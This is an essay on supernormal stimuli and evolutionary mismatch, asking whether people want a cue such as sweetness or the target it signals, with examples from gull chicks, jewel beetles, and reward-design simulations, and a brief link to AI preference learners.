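# Supernormal stimuli, evolutionary mismatch and whether people want the cue or the thing it stands for

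## Cues, targets and four answers to what a person wants

In nature, sweetness comes mostly from fruit and honey, and for early humans it was a fairly reliable sign of food energy. Shops now sell sweet drinks cheaply at all hours, and people reach for them even when artificial sweeteners leave them with almost no energy. People respond in a similar way to sexual images and to the flashing signs of a coming win on a slot machine. Each resembles or signals something that was worth having, and people go on responding when that thing is absent. Biologists and psychologists discuss such cases as supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch. Both topics raise the question of whether people want the cue or the thing it stood for. Anyone who tries to help other people get what they want has to take some view on this, including designers of AI systems that infer people's wants from what they do.

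The drink illustrates two terms. Sweetness is a *cue*, a perceptible feature that an organism responds to and that used to accompany something useful. The useful thing, here energy, is the *target*. *The Human Sweet Tooth*, a 2006 article on sweet taste, gives the usual account that sweetness is an easily detected chemical signal for nutrients, because sugar has calories. The article adds a second target, safety, because sweet things are rarely poisonous. Antifreeze is an exception that people introduced. It contains ethylene glycol, which is sweet but toxic and causes a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. In these poisonings the dog's sense of taste works normally, but the cue is present without the target.

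Organisms rely on cues because targets are hard to detect directly. The tongue registers sugar at once, while nourishment takes hours to arrive. A *proxy* is anything that people or animals pursue, or that someone rewards, in place of a target because it is easier to detect. Evolved cues are one kind of proxy, and people also create proxies on purpose. These are prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people pursue the measure itself. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' exam marks, the teachers may drill the pupils on past papers, which can raise marks without improving understanding. Similarly, a manufacturer can make food sweeter without increasing anything that sweetness used to indicate.

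Sweetness indicated energy, which is the target. Biologists explain why people evolved a liking for sweetness by how that liking affected *fitness*, an organism's expected success in leaving descendants. Natural selection favors traits that increase fitness. Energy and fitness are different, since a person can be very well fed and have no children.

### Exaggerated cues and changed environments

A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one for which the response evolved. The term comes from Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch ethologist, or biologist who studies animal behaviour. Ethologists had found that animals often ignore most of what they can see. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) described innate behaviour as a reaction to a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli.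 For instance, a male stickleback guarding its territory attacks crude models with red undersides far more than lifelike ones without the red. An animal that relies on so few features is vulnerable to any object that exaggerates them. Tinbergen limited his claim to innate behaviour, because he thought that many if not all learned reactions depend on a much fuller impression of the situation. A taste for a particular brand of cola is at least partly learned, so applying his claim to shoppers needs some argument.

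Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, took that step for general readers in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argued that human instincts for food, sex and territorial protection developed for life on the savannah ten thousand years ago and fit badly with crowded, technological societies. That date is approximate, and her argument depends little on it. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, date the start of agriculture to about 12,000 years ago and describe human adaptations as suited to the nomadic hunting and gathering that preceded it. In an essay with the same title as her book, Barrett lists super-sugary drinks, French fries, stuffed animals with huge eyes and diatribes about menacing enemies as supernormal stimuli that people make for themselves. She complains that evolutionary psychologists had adopted many of Tinbergen's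 ideas but neglected this one.

According to Barrett, animals encounter supernormal stimuli mostly when experimenters build them. Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) goes too far in saying that animals are overstimulated only in the laboratory. Yong and colleagues cite male jewel beetles that prefer beer bottles to females of their own species, because the bottles amplify the female's colour, gloss, texture and size. Barrett recommended that people learn to recognise and override their instincts, and that governments regulate supernormal stimuli where public health is at risk, though she allowed that not all such stimuli cause problems.

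It is less obvious than Barrett's list suggests that a can of cola meets the definition. *Superstimuli*, a reference page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on a similar product, the candy bar, which he says has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment. This is doubtful for sugar alone, since honey is mostly sugar, but the combination is a better candidate. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, notes that an object that combines several key features can draw a stronger response than almost any natural object, and a cold, fizzy, sweet drink may work this way. But to meet the definition, the drink must draw a stronger response than, say, ripe fruit, and Barrett's essay gives no evidence comparing the two.

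Whether a cue is exaggerated is also separate from whether it is empty, meaning that it comes without its target. A sugared drink provides the energy that sweetness used to indicate, and for many buyers too much of it. An artificially sweetened drink provides the cue, sweetness, without the target, energy. Either drink could be supernormal, but a weakly sweetened diet drink could be empty without being supernormal.

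*Evolutionary mismatch* occurs when a trait does harm because the environment now differs from the one in which the trait was selected. Yong and colleagues sort mismatches into three forms. First, a cue may be unusually strong, as with the beetles, or unusually weak, as when frogs in urban wetlands hear a weaker chorus than in natural breeding ponds. Second, something new may replace the cue, as when moths respond to street lamps instead of the moon and become trapped. Third, an animal may behave normally but come to harm, as when migrating birds fly into glass. Yong and colleagues count the human liking for sweetness as a mismatch because companies that mass-produce unhealthy food exploit it, which leads to metabolic and cardiovascular disease.

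Cofnas defines mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effects for which it was selected, or makes it worse at producing them, whether or not the organism suffers. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats, for example, that do nothing in a place without cats, yet the mice are better off there. Cofnas is arguing against an earlier definition by Lloyd and colleagues, which includes only harmful cases, and he fairly points out that many departures from ancestral life are good for people. The dispute over sweet drinks, however, concerns the narrower, harmful sense. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, a 2025 study of twins, reports that only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the UK met the recommendation for free sugar, and it lists tooth decay, type-2 diabetes and obesity among the health concerns behind such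 guidelines. Those figures show that intake is high, but not how much of it comes from an evolved liking and how much from price, advertising or habit.

### Why a response evolved and how it works now

Someone who asks why people like sweet drinks may want either of two explanations. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, traces the distinction to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who separated *proximate* questions, about how a mechanism works, from *ultimate* questions, about why organisms are the way they are. Mayr came to regret the associations of "ultimate" and later recommended "evolutionary" instead. Nesse adds that even the word "why" can wrongly suggest that evolution has purposes.

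Tinbergen divided each kind of explanation in two in 1963. A full proximate account covers a trait's mechanism and its development in the individual; a full evolutionary account covers the trait's history across species and its effect on fitness. Researchers have at least a partial answer for sweetness on all four counts:

- **Mechanism.** Sweet molecules bind mainly to a receptor that consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, and this sets off the signals behind the taste, as *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, a 2020 review, describes.
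- **Development.** Newborns already make positive faces and suck in response to sweet tastes, according to the twin study, and the 2020 review notes that the pleasure people take in sweetness changes over a lifetime.
- **History.** Most newborn mammals share the preference, which suggests that it is much older than humans.
- **Effect on fitness.** Sweetness led animals to energy. The wording in the literature is cautious here. The 2020 review calls this a hypothesis, and the twin study reports a general belief that the innate liking draws infants to breast milk.

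Even if all of this is right, it leaves open what the person with the drink wants. The evolutionary half is that ancestors who liked sweetness took in more energy and, on average, left more descendants. That history is compatible with a descendant who wants energy, and equally with one who has never heard of calories and cares only about the taste. Similarly, to use Nesse's example, the capacity for fever gives a selective advantage, but nobody concludes that a feverish patient wants a high temperature.

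The proximate half comes closer, because it includes a person's motives. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (2021) classes explanations by intentional decisions and motives as proximate. *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* (2016), which uses unhealthy eating as its example, counts preferences and cravings as proximate, along with metabolism, the food cues in a person's surroundings and social norms about eating. So if there is a fact about what the drinker wants, a complete proximate account would have to include it, but a partial one might not. Yong and colleagues, for example, write the evolved response to sweetness as an if–then rule: if there is sweet food, then eat it immediately. This rule gives the trigger for eating but not the person's purpose in eating, so the person may want more than sweetness even though the rule doesn't mention energy. Someone who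 picks up a phone when it rings follows a rule of the same form, and most people who do so want to talk to the caller and have no interest in the ringing.

### Four candidates

There are at least four things that the person reaching for the drink might want, and they call for different kinds of help.

| What the person wants | What a helper would supply | Would a calorie-free sweet drink do? |
|---|---|---|
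| The sweet sensation | Anything that tastes as sweet as the person likes | Yes |
| The pleasure the sensation gives | Whatever the person would enjoy most, sweet or not | Yes, if the person enjoys it as much |
| The energy or nourishment that sweetness used to signal | Food that meets the body's needs, or nothing if the person has eaten enough | No |
| Reproductive success | Whatever would most increase the person's expected number of descendants | No, except by accident |

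If the person wants the sensation, a friend who does their shopping only has to get the taste right. Sugar and sweetener are then interchangeable, as long as the person can't tell them apart.

If the person wants the pleasure, it is harder for a friend to choose what to buy. Sensation and pleasure usually arrive together, but by the third can the drink tastes as sweet as before and the person may be sick of it. A friend trying to provide sweetness would bring a fourth, while one trying to provide pleasure would stop, bring something salty or put on some music. The second friend has no reason to stick to drinks, and would have a reason to bring a drug if it gave more enjoyment with no ill effects.

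If the person wants nourishment, the friend needs to know about the person's body as well as their tastes. The friend might give a hungry child milk and a sandwich, but give water to an office worker who has just had lunch, and the office worker might well complain. The friend and the person can disagree about whether the friend helped, which would hardly happen if the person wanted the sensation.

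Of the four answers, reproductive success gives the friend the least reason to buy a drink. The friend would instead arrange medical care, introduce the person to possible partners, and perhaps object to contraception. Few people would recognise this as a response to their thirst. Whether that counts against the answer depends on what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another, and philosophers disagree about that. A person may also want several of these things at once, or want the sensation on one day and the energy on another, after a long run.

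The same choice arises for a *preference learner*, a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, such as a grocery app that suggests items based on past purchases. Suppose someone buys a sugared drink every afternoon. The drink supplies sweetness, pleasure and energy together, so the purchases fit the first three answers equally well. They would even fit the fourth if the buyer believed that energy helps in having children. If the app suggests another can the next day, it is in effect treating the sensation or the pleasure as what the buyer wants, whether or not anyone designed it to. A switch to the calorie-free version would be some evidence that the buyer doesn't want the energy, although they may just not have read the label.

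Writers on supernormal stimuli sometimes pick an answer unintentionally by how they define the term. The Alignment Forum page defines superstimuli as modern inventions that satisfy desires better than anything in the ancestral environment could, while being detrimental to survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. If a candy bar satisfies the desire, then the desire was for the sensation or the pleasure. Cofnas instead treats supernormal stimuli as a kind of misrepresentation: the organism registers an object as a clear example of some important type, such as a mate, when it may not be one. He is writing about biological function and makes no claim about what anyone wants. But a reader who applies his wording to desire will tend to think the drinker is mistaken, which is wrong if the drinker only ever wanted the taste. One of his examples is the suburban lawn, which is greener and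 more even than any ancestral grassland. Owners maintain it with chemicals that can reduce their fertility. Cofnas grants that they get some aesthetic pleasure in return, but how far that makes up for the risk depends on which of the four things they wanted.

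## Why natural selection builds preferences for cues

Natural selection sorts traits by fitness, yet people want steak, sex and sweet drinks rather than wanting descendants above all and choosing their food and mates accordingly. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people care about anything else if descendants are what counts in evolution. They answer that an animal can act well on a desire for descendants only if it knows what leads to them, and that selection has no practical way to supply that knowledge.

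### What an animal cannot know

When an animal decides whether to eat a berry, any effect on its descendants is far in the future. Even afterwards, it could not observe its own fitness, because fitness is the expected number of young rather than the actual number. An animal that ate the berries and raised six young may have a good diet or may have been lucky.

People would take too long to learn by trial and error what leads to a successful birth. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and this rate varies with the mate's age and health. Someone who learned only from births would get a few results in a lifetime, each with many possible causes.

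Learning from experience can also come too late. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each visit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snake bite and is otherwise uneventful. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise causes serious discomfort. The mushroom is deadlier, but someone who eats it will probably fall ill, survive and learn to avoid it, while someone who keeps crossing the swamp gets no warning before the fatal bite. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore expect selection to build in a fear of snakes but to leave people to learn about mushrooms mostly from experience.

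Selection can build preferences for cues because it can change how strongly an animal responds to things it detects, including states of its own body such as hunger. If animals differ slightly in how much they like carrots, those whose choices work out best will leave more descendants, however complicated the link between carrots and breeding. The animals don't have to know about vitamin A, but they do have to respond to something they can detect. The anthropologist Donald Symons points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that selection cannot have designed men's minds to detect a woman's age itself, only visible features that reliably went with age in past environments, as sweetness went with energy.

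### When following a cue pays

A cue is sometimes wrong, and whether an animal should rely on it depends on how often. Take an invented case in which a forager finds food that tastes sweet. Eating it costs 4 units of fitness in time and exposure to predators. It brings 10 units if the food is nourishing and nothing if it isn't. A cue-follower eats whatever tastes sweet. A target-checker first spends 1 unit finding out whether the food is nourishing, perhaps by eating a morsel and waiting, and goes on to eat only if it is. Suppose that 90% of sweet foods are nourishing in the ancestral environment and 30% in the modern one. The average payoffs per food are then:

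| | Ancestral environment (90%) | Modern environment (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-follower | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5.0 | 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1.0 |
| Target-checker | 0.9 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 4.4 | 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 0.8 |

In the ancestral environment the cue-follower does better, so selection would favour it. In the modern environment it loses an average of 1 unit per food and would do better to ignore sweet things. The checker's only advantage is saving 4 units whenever it skips an empty food. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it uses less than 4 times the share of foods that are empty, which is 0.4 units in the ancestral environment and 2.8 in the modern one. When checking uses 1 unit, cue-following does better as long as more than 75% of sweet foods are nourishing. So a cue can be wrong fairly often without selection favouring a more accurate strategy.

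A forager that checks for the thing a cue stands for is also pursuing a proxy for fitness. To check for descendants instead, it would have to wait until its young had grown up and bred.

### When selection favours a liking for food

The cue-follower in this example has no beliefs about whether eating is wise. Samuelson and Swinkels consider an agent that does have such beliefs and acts on them, and ask whether selection would still give it a liking for food. They represent what the agent wants by *utility*, a number attached to each possible outcome, and assume that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

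Their agent decides once whether to accept or reject an option, such as eating. Accepting leads to success with probability p and rejecting with probability q, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent doesn't know p or q. It receives a noisy signal about each and uses one fixed rule to turn any signal into an estimated probability. Success gives it a utility of 1 and failure 0. Eating itself adds a utility y, whatever happens afterwards, so y measures the agent's liking for food.

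Write Δ for the true advantage of eating, p − q, and δ for the agent's estimate of that advantage. The agent eats whenever y + δ is greater than 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the liking that maximises fitness satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

The liking should make the agent indifferent exactly when eating makes no difference, on average, to its chance of success. If the agent's estimates are already right at the point of indifference, the best value of y is zero. Such an agent would eat because it understood that eating helps it reproduce, and any extra liking for food would only make its choices worse.

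In one of their examples, the agent's estimates are poor. It sees its exact chance of success if it eats, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it doesn't eat is always one third, but its signal about this is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent takes both signals at face value, so it overestimates its chance without food, putting it at a half on average. When its estimated advantage from eating is t, the true advantage averages 1/6 + t/2. The best liking for food, y, makes this average zero when t = −y, so y = 1/3. The agent succeeds 50% of the time with no liking for food and about 52.5% of the time with the best one. If it knew its true chance without food, it would succeed about 55.6% of the time. The best liking therefore recovers a little under half of what the agent loses through bad information.

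So the strength of a liking need not match the value of the thing liked. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that people need no built-in liking for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. A liking is useful where people misjudge the consequences, and its usefulness depends on how they misjudge them in close cases. On this account, the human sweet tooth is a sign that our ancestors judged food unreliably.

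The same reasoning explains why a cue attracts people more when it is in front of them. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a hunter's beliefs about the danger of a trip were usually worth heeding, but a belief that food would stay plentiful was not, because famine could return after many good years. Selection would therefore favour a stronger push towards eating food at hand than towards going out to get it. In one numerical example, the best push is 3/8 when the option is present to the senses and 1/8 when it is not. They model the difference as a loss of utility from passing up something present, which is why cashews are easier to resist in the pantry than in a bowl on the table. They stress that such temptation could have been useful to our ancestors and so need not be a product of mismatch.

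All of this depends on the agent using one rule for every signal. If it could treat each kind of signal correctly, selection would only have to make it want success. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but they argue that any brain's methods must be coarse compared with the range of situations it meets. A better single rule would not remove the need for likings either. In a richer version of their example, the chance of success without food differs from one kind of situation to another, and any given rule makes y = 0 the best choice for only one value of that chance.

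Their agent wants success as well as food. They fix the utility of success at 1 and note that a value of zero or less would be harmful. So the model explains why people enjoy eating, but not why anyone would be indifferent to descendants. It does suggest when a desire for descendants would make no difference to behavior. In another of their examples, the agent has no useful information about an option that is good on average, and the optimal liking for it is so strong that the agent always accepts it. An observer could not tell this agent from one with no interest in descendants.

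### Simulated agents that learn

Samuelson and Swinkels give their agent a rule for forming beliefs from the start. They also draw on a 2001 paper by the economist Arthur Robson to consider an animal that has to learn, which would have too few results to learn from if it valued only descendants. It could learn from what it ate if it also valued certain nutrients.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explored a similar idea by simulation. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward, where the reward is simply a number. They kept this reward separate from fitness, the score by which they judged the agent's whole life. The optimal reward r* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness once the agent has learned from it:

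r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)].

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a unit of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst as well as hunger. Every reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. Agents penalised too heavily for thirst spent so much time avoiding it that they ate too little.

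In another experiment, food came in two boxes, but both were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still gave opening a box a higher value than leaving both closed. The agent therefore opened empty boxes early on, and when food appeared it already knew where the boxes were and how to use them. It did well by pursuing a cue before the cue came with any food.

The largest gap appears in a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reported in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could not see a worm until reaching it, and each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms the bird ate in its lifetime of 10,000 steps. A bird rewarded only for eating averaged about 1 worm, and one that moved at random averaged about 61. The best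 reward gave some weight to eating and much more to actions the bird had not tried recently. Birds with this reward averaged about 409 worms.

The eating-only bird did so badly because it planned as if it could learn everything relevant from its current surroundings. It kept expecting worms where it had found them before, and it got stuck. Adding a reward for trying neglected actions led it to explore the other corridors but didn't correct its mistaken belief.

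These experiments show that the effect can be large, but they are weaker evidence about how animals evolved. The search for the optimal reward includes the fitness-based one, so the optimal reward can never do worse. The researchers also designed the environments and chose which features a reward could respond to, partly on a hunch about what would help. They acknowledge that an agent with a long enough life, an unchanging world and a sufficiently good learning method would do as well as possible with a simple fitness-based reward. Animals lack these advantages, which is the main reason to think the result applies to them. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, note that the designer of a limited agent can also benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

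The simulations' implications for desire are less clear. The thirst penalty is a number that drives learning, and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, leaves open what, if anything, a reward function corresponds to in people.

### Executing adaptations

Without simulations, evolutionary psychologists had already reached the similar conclusion that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. In 1988, Robin Dunbar had suggested that the varied social behaviour within a species might follow from one deep rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity. Symons, citing a 1987 argument by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, replied that no such rule could exist. It would be like a chess program whose only instruction was "win", which is correct but doesn't help it choose a move.

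An agent that wants only success could exist under some conditions. A program that could play millions of practice games might get a long way on wins and losses alone, and Samuelson and Swinkels' perfectly informed agent does best when it wants only success. But an animal has one life and cannot replay it with different choices.

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay by Yudkowsky, popularised the claim and credits a 1992 chapter by Tooby and Cosmides. Yudkowsky argues that taste buds have not changed now that calories are plentiful, just as a Phillips screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. He also writes that nobody whose deliberate goal was genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving, which is an overstatement because one cookie hardly affects anyone's fertility.

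Symons has a better example, from a 1985 study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, which had arrived recently and obviously damaged their health. Some Efe would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back for a supply that lasted 12 hours. Men who smoked tended to have fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to marry. This is hard to explain if the Efe were pursuing fitness, but much easier if the drugs happened to affect brain mechanisms that had evolved for other purposes.

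Symons was also answering the anthropologist Paul Turke, who emphasised that people imagine and plan. As Symons describes Turke's view, consciousness evolved to build scenarios from the output of more specialised mechanisms, so that people could cope with the new social conditions that culture kept creating. If people can cope this way, they might come close to maximising fitness even in a world their ancestors never saw.

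Symons had himself described humans as active assessors and planners, but the ability to plan doesn't determine what people's goals are. He listed pleasure, self-esteem, status and sexual partners among the things people seek, and he noted that people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could.

Better information often doesn't change what attracts people, which counts against the view that they maximise fitness as well as their poor information allows. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that most people remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. In their model, the news changes the estimate δ but not the built-in utility y. Similarly, someone who learns that a drink has no calories may decide not to buy it, but they will probably still like the taste.

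Planning is more relevant to whether people want nourishment. A person can learn what nourishment is, decide that it matters and plan a week's meals around it, though no ancestor had the idea. The term "adaptation-executer" describes how people got their built-in likings, and it doesn't rule out desires they acquire later. So the evidence counts against the view that the drinker wants reproductive success, but much less against the view that the drinker wants nourishment.

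### What a genome can specify

According to one argument, natural selection could not have built in a desire for nourishment itself, because of limits on what a genome can specify. Genes can build a receptor that responds to sugar and connect it to the brain circuits that control eating, since both develop in much the same way in every infant. Genes could therefore attach a liking to the taste. But a child acquires the concept of nourishment later, from meals, parents and school. Nothing in the genes fixes in advance which pattern of brain activity will represent that concept, so they would have no way to attach a liking to it.

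Samuelson and Swinkels offer partial support, for a different reason. They argue that mutations can easily adjust the strength of an urge or produce a preference for symmetrical features, whereas building in knowledge means searching through vastly more possibilities. They accept that people seem to have some innate knowledge of grammar, but a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands. This makes innate knowledge of nutrition unlikely, but it doesn't show that genes can't attach value to something a person learns.

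Genes might shape preferences indirectly. Symons proposed that people unconsciously average the faces they see and use the result as a standard of attractiveness. He called the hypothesis rough and preliminary, but if it is right, genes supply only the averaging procedure, the faces come from the person's surroundings, and no gene specifies the resulting preference. The reward that worked best for the worm-hunting bird was similar in that it depended on the bird's record of its own past actions as well as on what it could sense at the time.

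People might therefore develop a desire for nourishment even if a genome cannot specify one. A child who likes sweetness and dislikes hunger may come to value foods that seem to provide sweetness and prevent hunger, and learning from gut signals is one way this could happen. One child might end up valuing sugar, and another a breakfast that keeps them full until lunch.

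## How an exaggerated cue comes to beat the natural one

Herring gull chicks get their first meals by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip. The pecks prompt the parent to regurgitate food. Chicks peck this way soon after hatching, without having to learn it, so biologists can use them to find out which features an inexperienced animal responds to and how it responds to exaggerated versions of those features.

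### Gull chicks and model bills

In 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported showing newly hatched gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, even though it looked little like a gull. The rod became a standard example of a supernormal stimulus, but Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference in pecking statistically.

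Tinbergen's famous 1948 experiment tested the colour of the spot, using cardboard heads with yellow bills and patches of various colours. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited*, though later writers often cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen had presented the red-patched head more often than the others. He later decided that this error explained the result and adjusted his figures.

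Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models in Leiden when he moved to Oxford, and that ten Cate noticed discrepancies between the sheets and the published data. Ten Cate wrote in an essay that Tinbergen's later descriptions departed more and more from the original data, even about when and how he had done the experiment.

Ten Cate and colleagues then ran the experiment both ways with replicas of the models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately, so it was again not the favourite. When they showed every patch equally often, the chicks preferred red, and the order of the other patches did not change. Tinbergen's adjusted result was therefore about right, although he never ran the experiment with equal showings.

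That replication concerned the natural colour and not the striped rod. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on chicks of a closely related species that also has a red spot. She compared it with a card model of an adult's head in three separate tests. The average numbers of pecks in 30 seconds were:

| | First test (31 chicks) | Second test (22 chicks) | Third test (22 chicks) |
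|---|---|---|---|
| Striped red rod | 21.7 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| Model head | 17.1 | 10.4 | 20.1 |

The rod's advantage was statistically significant in the first two tests but not in the third. The rod's score hardly changed, while the score for the same type of model head varied by a factor of two. Perhaps the chicks in the third test were already pecking nearly as fast as they could. The rod can be a much stronger stimulus than a model head or only slightly stronger.

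In the second test, Ross-Smith also gave the model head one feature of the rod at a time. White stripes raised the score from 10.4 to 17.1. A red bill alone raised it to 13.9, though that increase could be due to chance, and making the bill longer or thinner made almost no difference. The four increases add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.5 over the head.

The usual account, that the rod is an exaggerated bill, doesn't easily explain why the stripes matter, because no gull has white stripes on its bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the bill as a chick sees it from below, with the spot looking long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of the head, and chicks pecked at it no more than at the head in profile. She suggests instead that the rod resembles food. Parents often feed young chicks reddish, segmented worms, and an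 earlier study had found that chicks call to model heads but are fairly quiet with rods, even when they peck at them vigorously. She could not rule out that the response is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

The rod therefore still shows that an artificial object can outdo a model of the natural one, but it is a weaker example of exaggeration because its most effective feature may come from a different natural object.

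### Large eggs and beer bottles

Tinbergen and his students offered nesting birds plaster eggs of various sizes and markings, and most birds preferred eggs larger than their own, with stronger colours and bolder markings. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the species with exaggerated preferences for egg size or colour. Size is a plausible cue because, as she notes, gull chicks from larger eggs are bigger and in better condition. A parent that favoured larger eggs would often have favoured healthier chicks, although a plaster egg contains no chick, whatever its size.

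*Beetles on the Bottle*, a short note by Gwynne and Rentz (1983), describes male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles. Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. After seeing several males on discarded bottles, the two entomologists placed four bottles side by side in the open. Two of them attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males mounted the bottles in all. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their report that none of the beetles left until the researchers removed them. One stayed on while ants bit it. Rentz told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that he had seen pieces of many beetles on the ground by some of the more attractive bottles.

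This is vivid evidence that males will court a bottle even when it does them great harm. But the test offered them only bottles, so it doesn't support the claim, common in later accounts, that they prefer a bottle to a female within reach. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the brown colour and the light reflecting from small bumps on the glass attract the males. To confirm this, someone would have to test clear or smooth bottles as well.

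Live Science also reports an evolutionary explanation, that males lose little by an occasional mating error because sperm takes little energy to produce. This explains why a male would accept a poor likeness of a female, but not why an animal would respond more to a likeness than to the real thing.

### Generalisation and peak shift

One explanation comes from experiments on learning. An experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one. The animal will also respond to new stimuli, an effect psychologists call *generalisation*. It often responds most to a new stimulus that lies beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Hanson reported this effect, called *peak shift*, in 1959.

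The usual explanation is that the animal learns two tendencies. Reward makes it inclined to respond to the rewarded stimulus and, less strongly, to similar ones. Lack of reward makes it inclined to hold back from the unrewarded stimulus and similar ones. Its behavior depends on the difference in strength between the two tendencies. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, a review of tests of animals' emotional states, draws both as bell-shaped curves.

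To take an invented example, let the rewarded stimulus have the value 10 on some feature, such as size, and the unrewarded one the value 8. Suppose that the tendency to hold back is half as strong as the tendency to respond, and that both fade with distance at the same rate. The response to a stimulus of size x might then be

R(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.5 exp(−(x − 8)²/8).

The response is 0.70 at the rewarded value of 10 and peaks at 0.74 at about 10.6. Moving from 10 to 10.6 slightly weakens the animal's learned tendency to approach, but it weakens the tendency to avoid the unrewarded stimulus more. Further out, there is no avoidance left to reduce, so the response falls as approach weakens, reaching 0.13 at 14.

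Peak shift therefore predicts a preference for mild exaggeration. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes it as a directional but limited preference. The effect can be small. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees responded about as much to a stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one as to the rewarded one itself. Contrary to some predictions, chicks in *Generalization of color by chickens* shifted less after learning a fine distinction between colours than after learning a coarse one.

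When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the striped rod, her gull chicks also preferred an intermediate range, pecking most at rods of 3 to 4.5 millimetres and less at thinner or thicker ones. But learned peak shift cannot explain their behaviour, because many of the chicks had hatched in an incubator and no one had trained them to tell one bill from another.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) argues that learned and evolved responses are alike. It reviews experiments by psychologists, who mostly study learning, and by ethologists, who mostly study innate behaviour. Patterns of generalisation were largely the same in animals as different as insects and birds, and the paper concludes that peak shift and supernormal stimulation do not differ in principle. If that is right, natural selection can shift an innate response in the same way that training shifts a learned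 one. Ancestors that responded to the wrong things left fewer descendants, so the response shifted away from those things.

### Values that selection never tested

Staddon (1975) pointed out in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that selection never penalised responses to stimulus values that animals never met. If a species' nests sometimes contain pebbles a little smaller than its eggs, birds that sit on the pebbles waste effort, so selection weakens the response to small objects. But no bird ever finds an egg the size of a football, so a bird that would sit on one leaves as many descendants as a bird that would ignore it.

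This explains why selection would not remove a preference for giant eggs, but not why the preference exists. It exists because the pebbles are all smaller than eggs. "The bigger the better" is a simple rule that keeps the bird off pebbles, and it works as well as a more complicated rule that also rejects giant eggs. If the harmful objects had been slightly larger than eggs, the same reasoning would predict a preference for eggs that are too small. Researchers can test whether a preference runs in the predicted direction if they know which lookalikes the animal's ancestors had to avoid.

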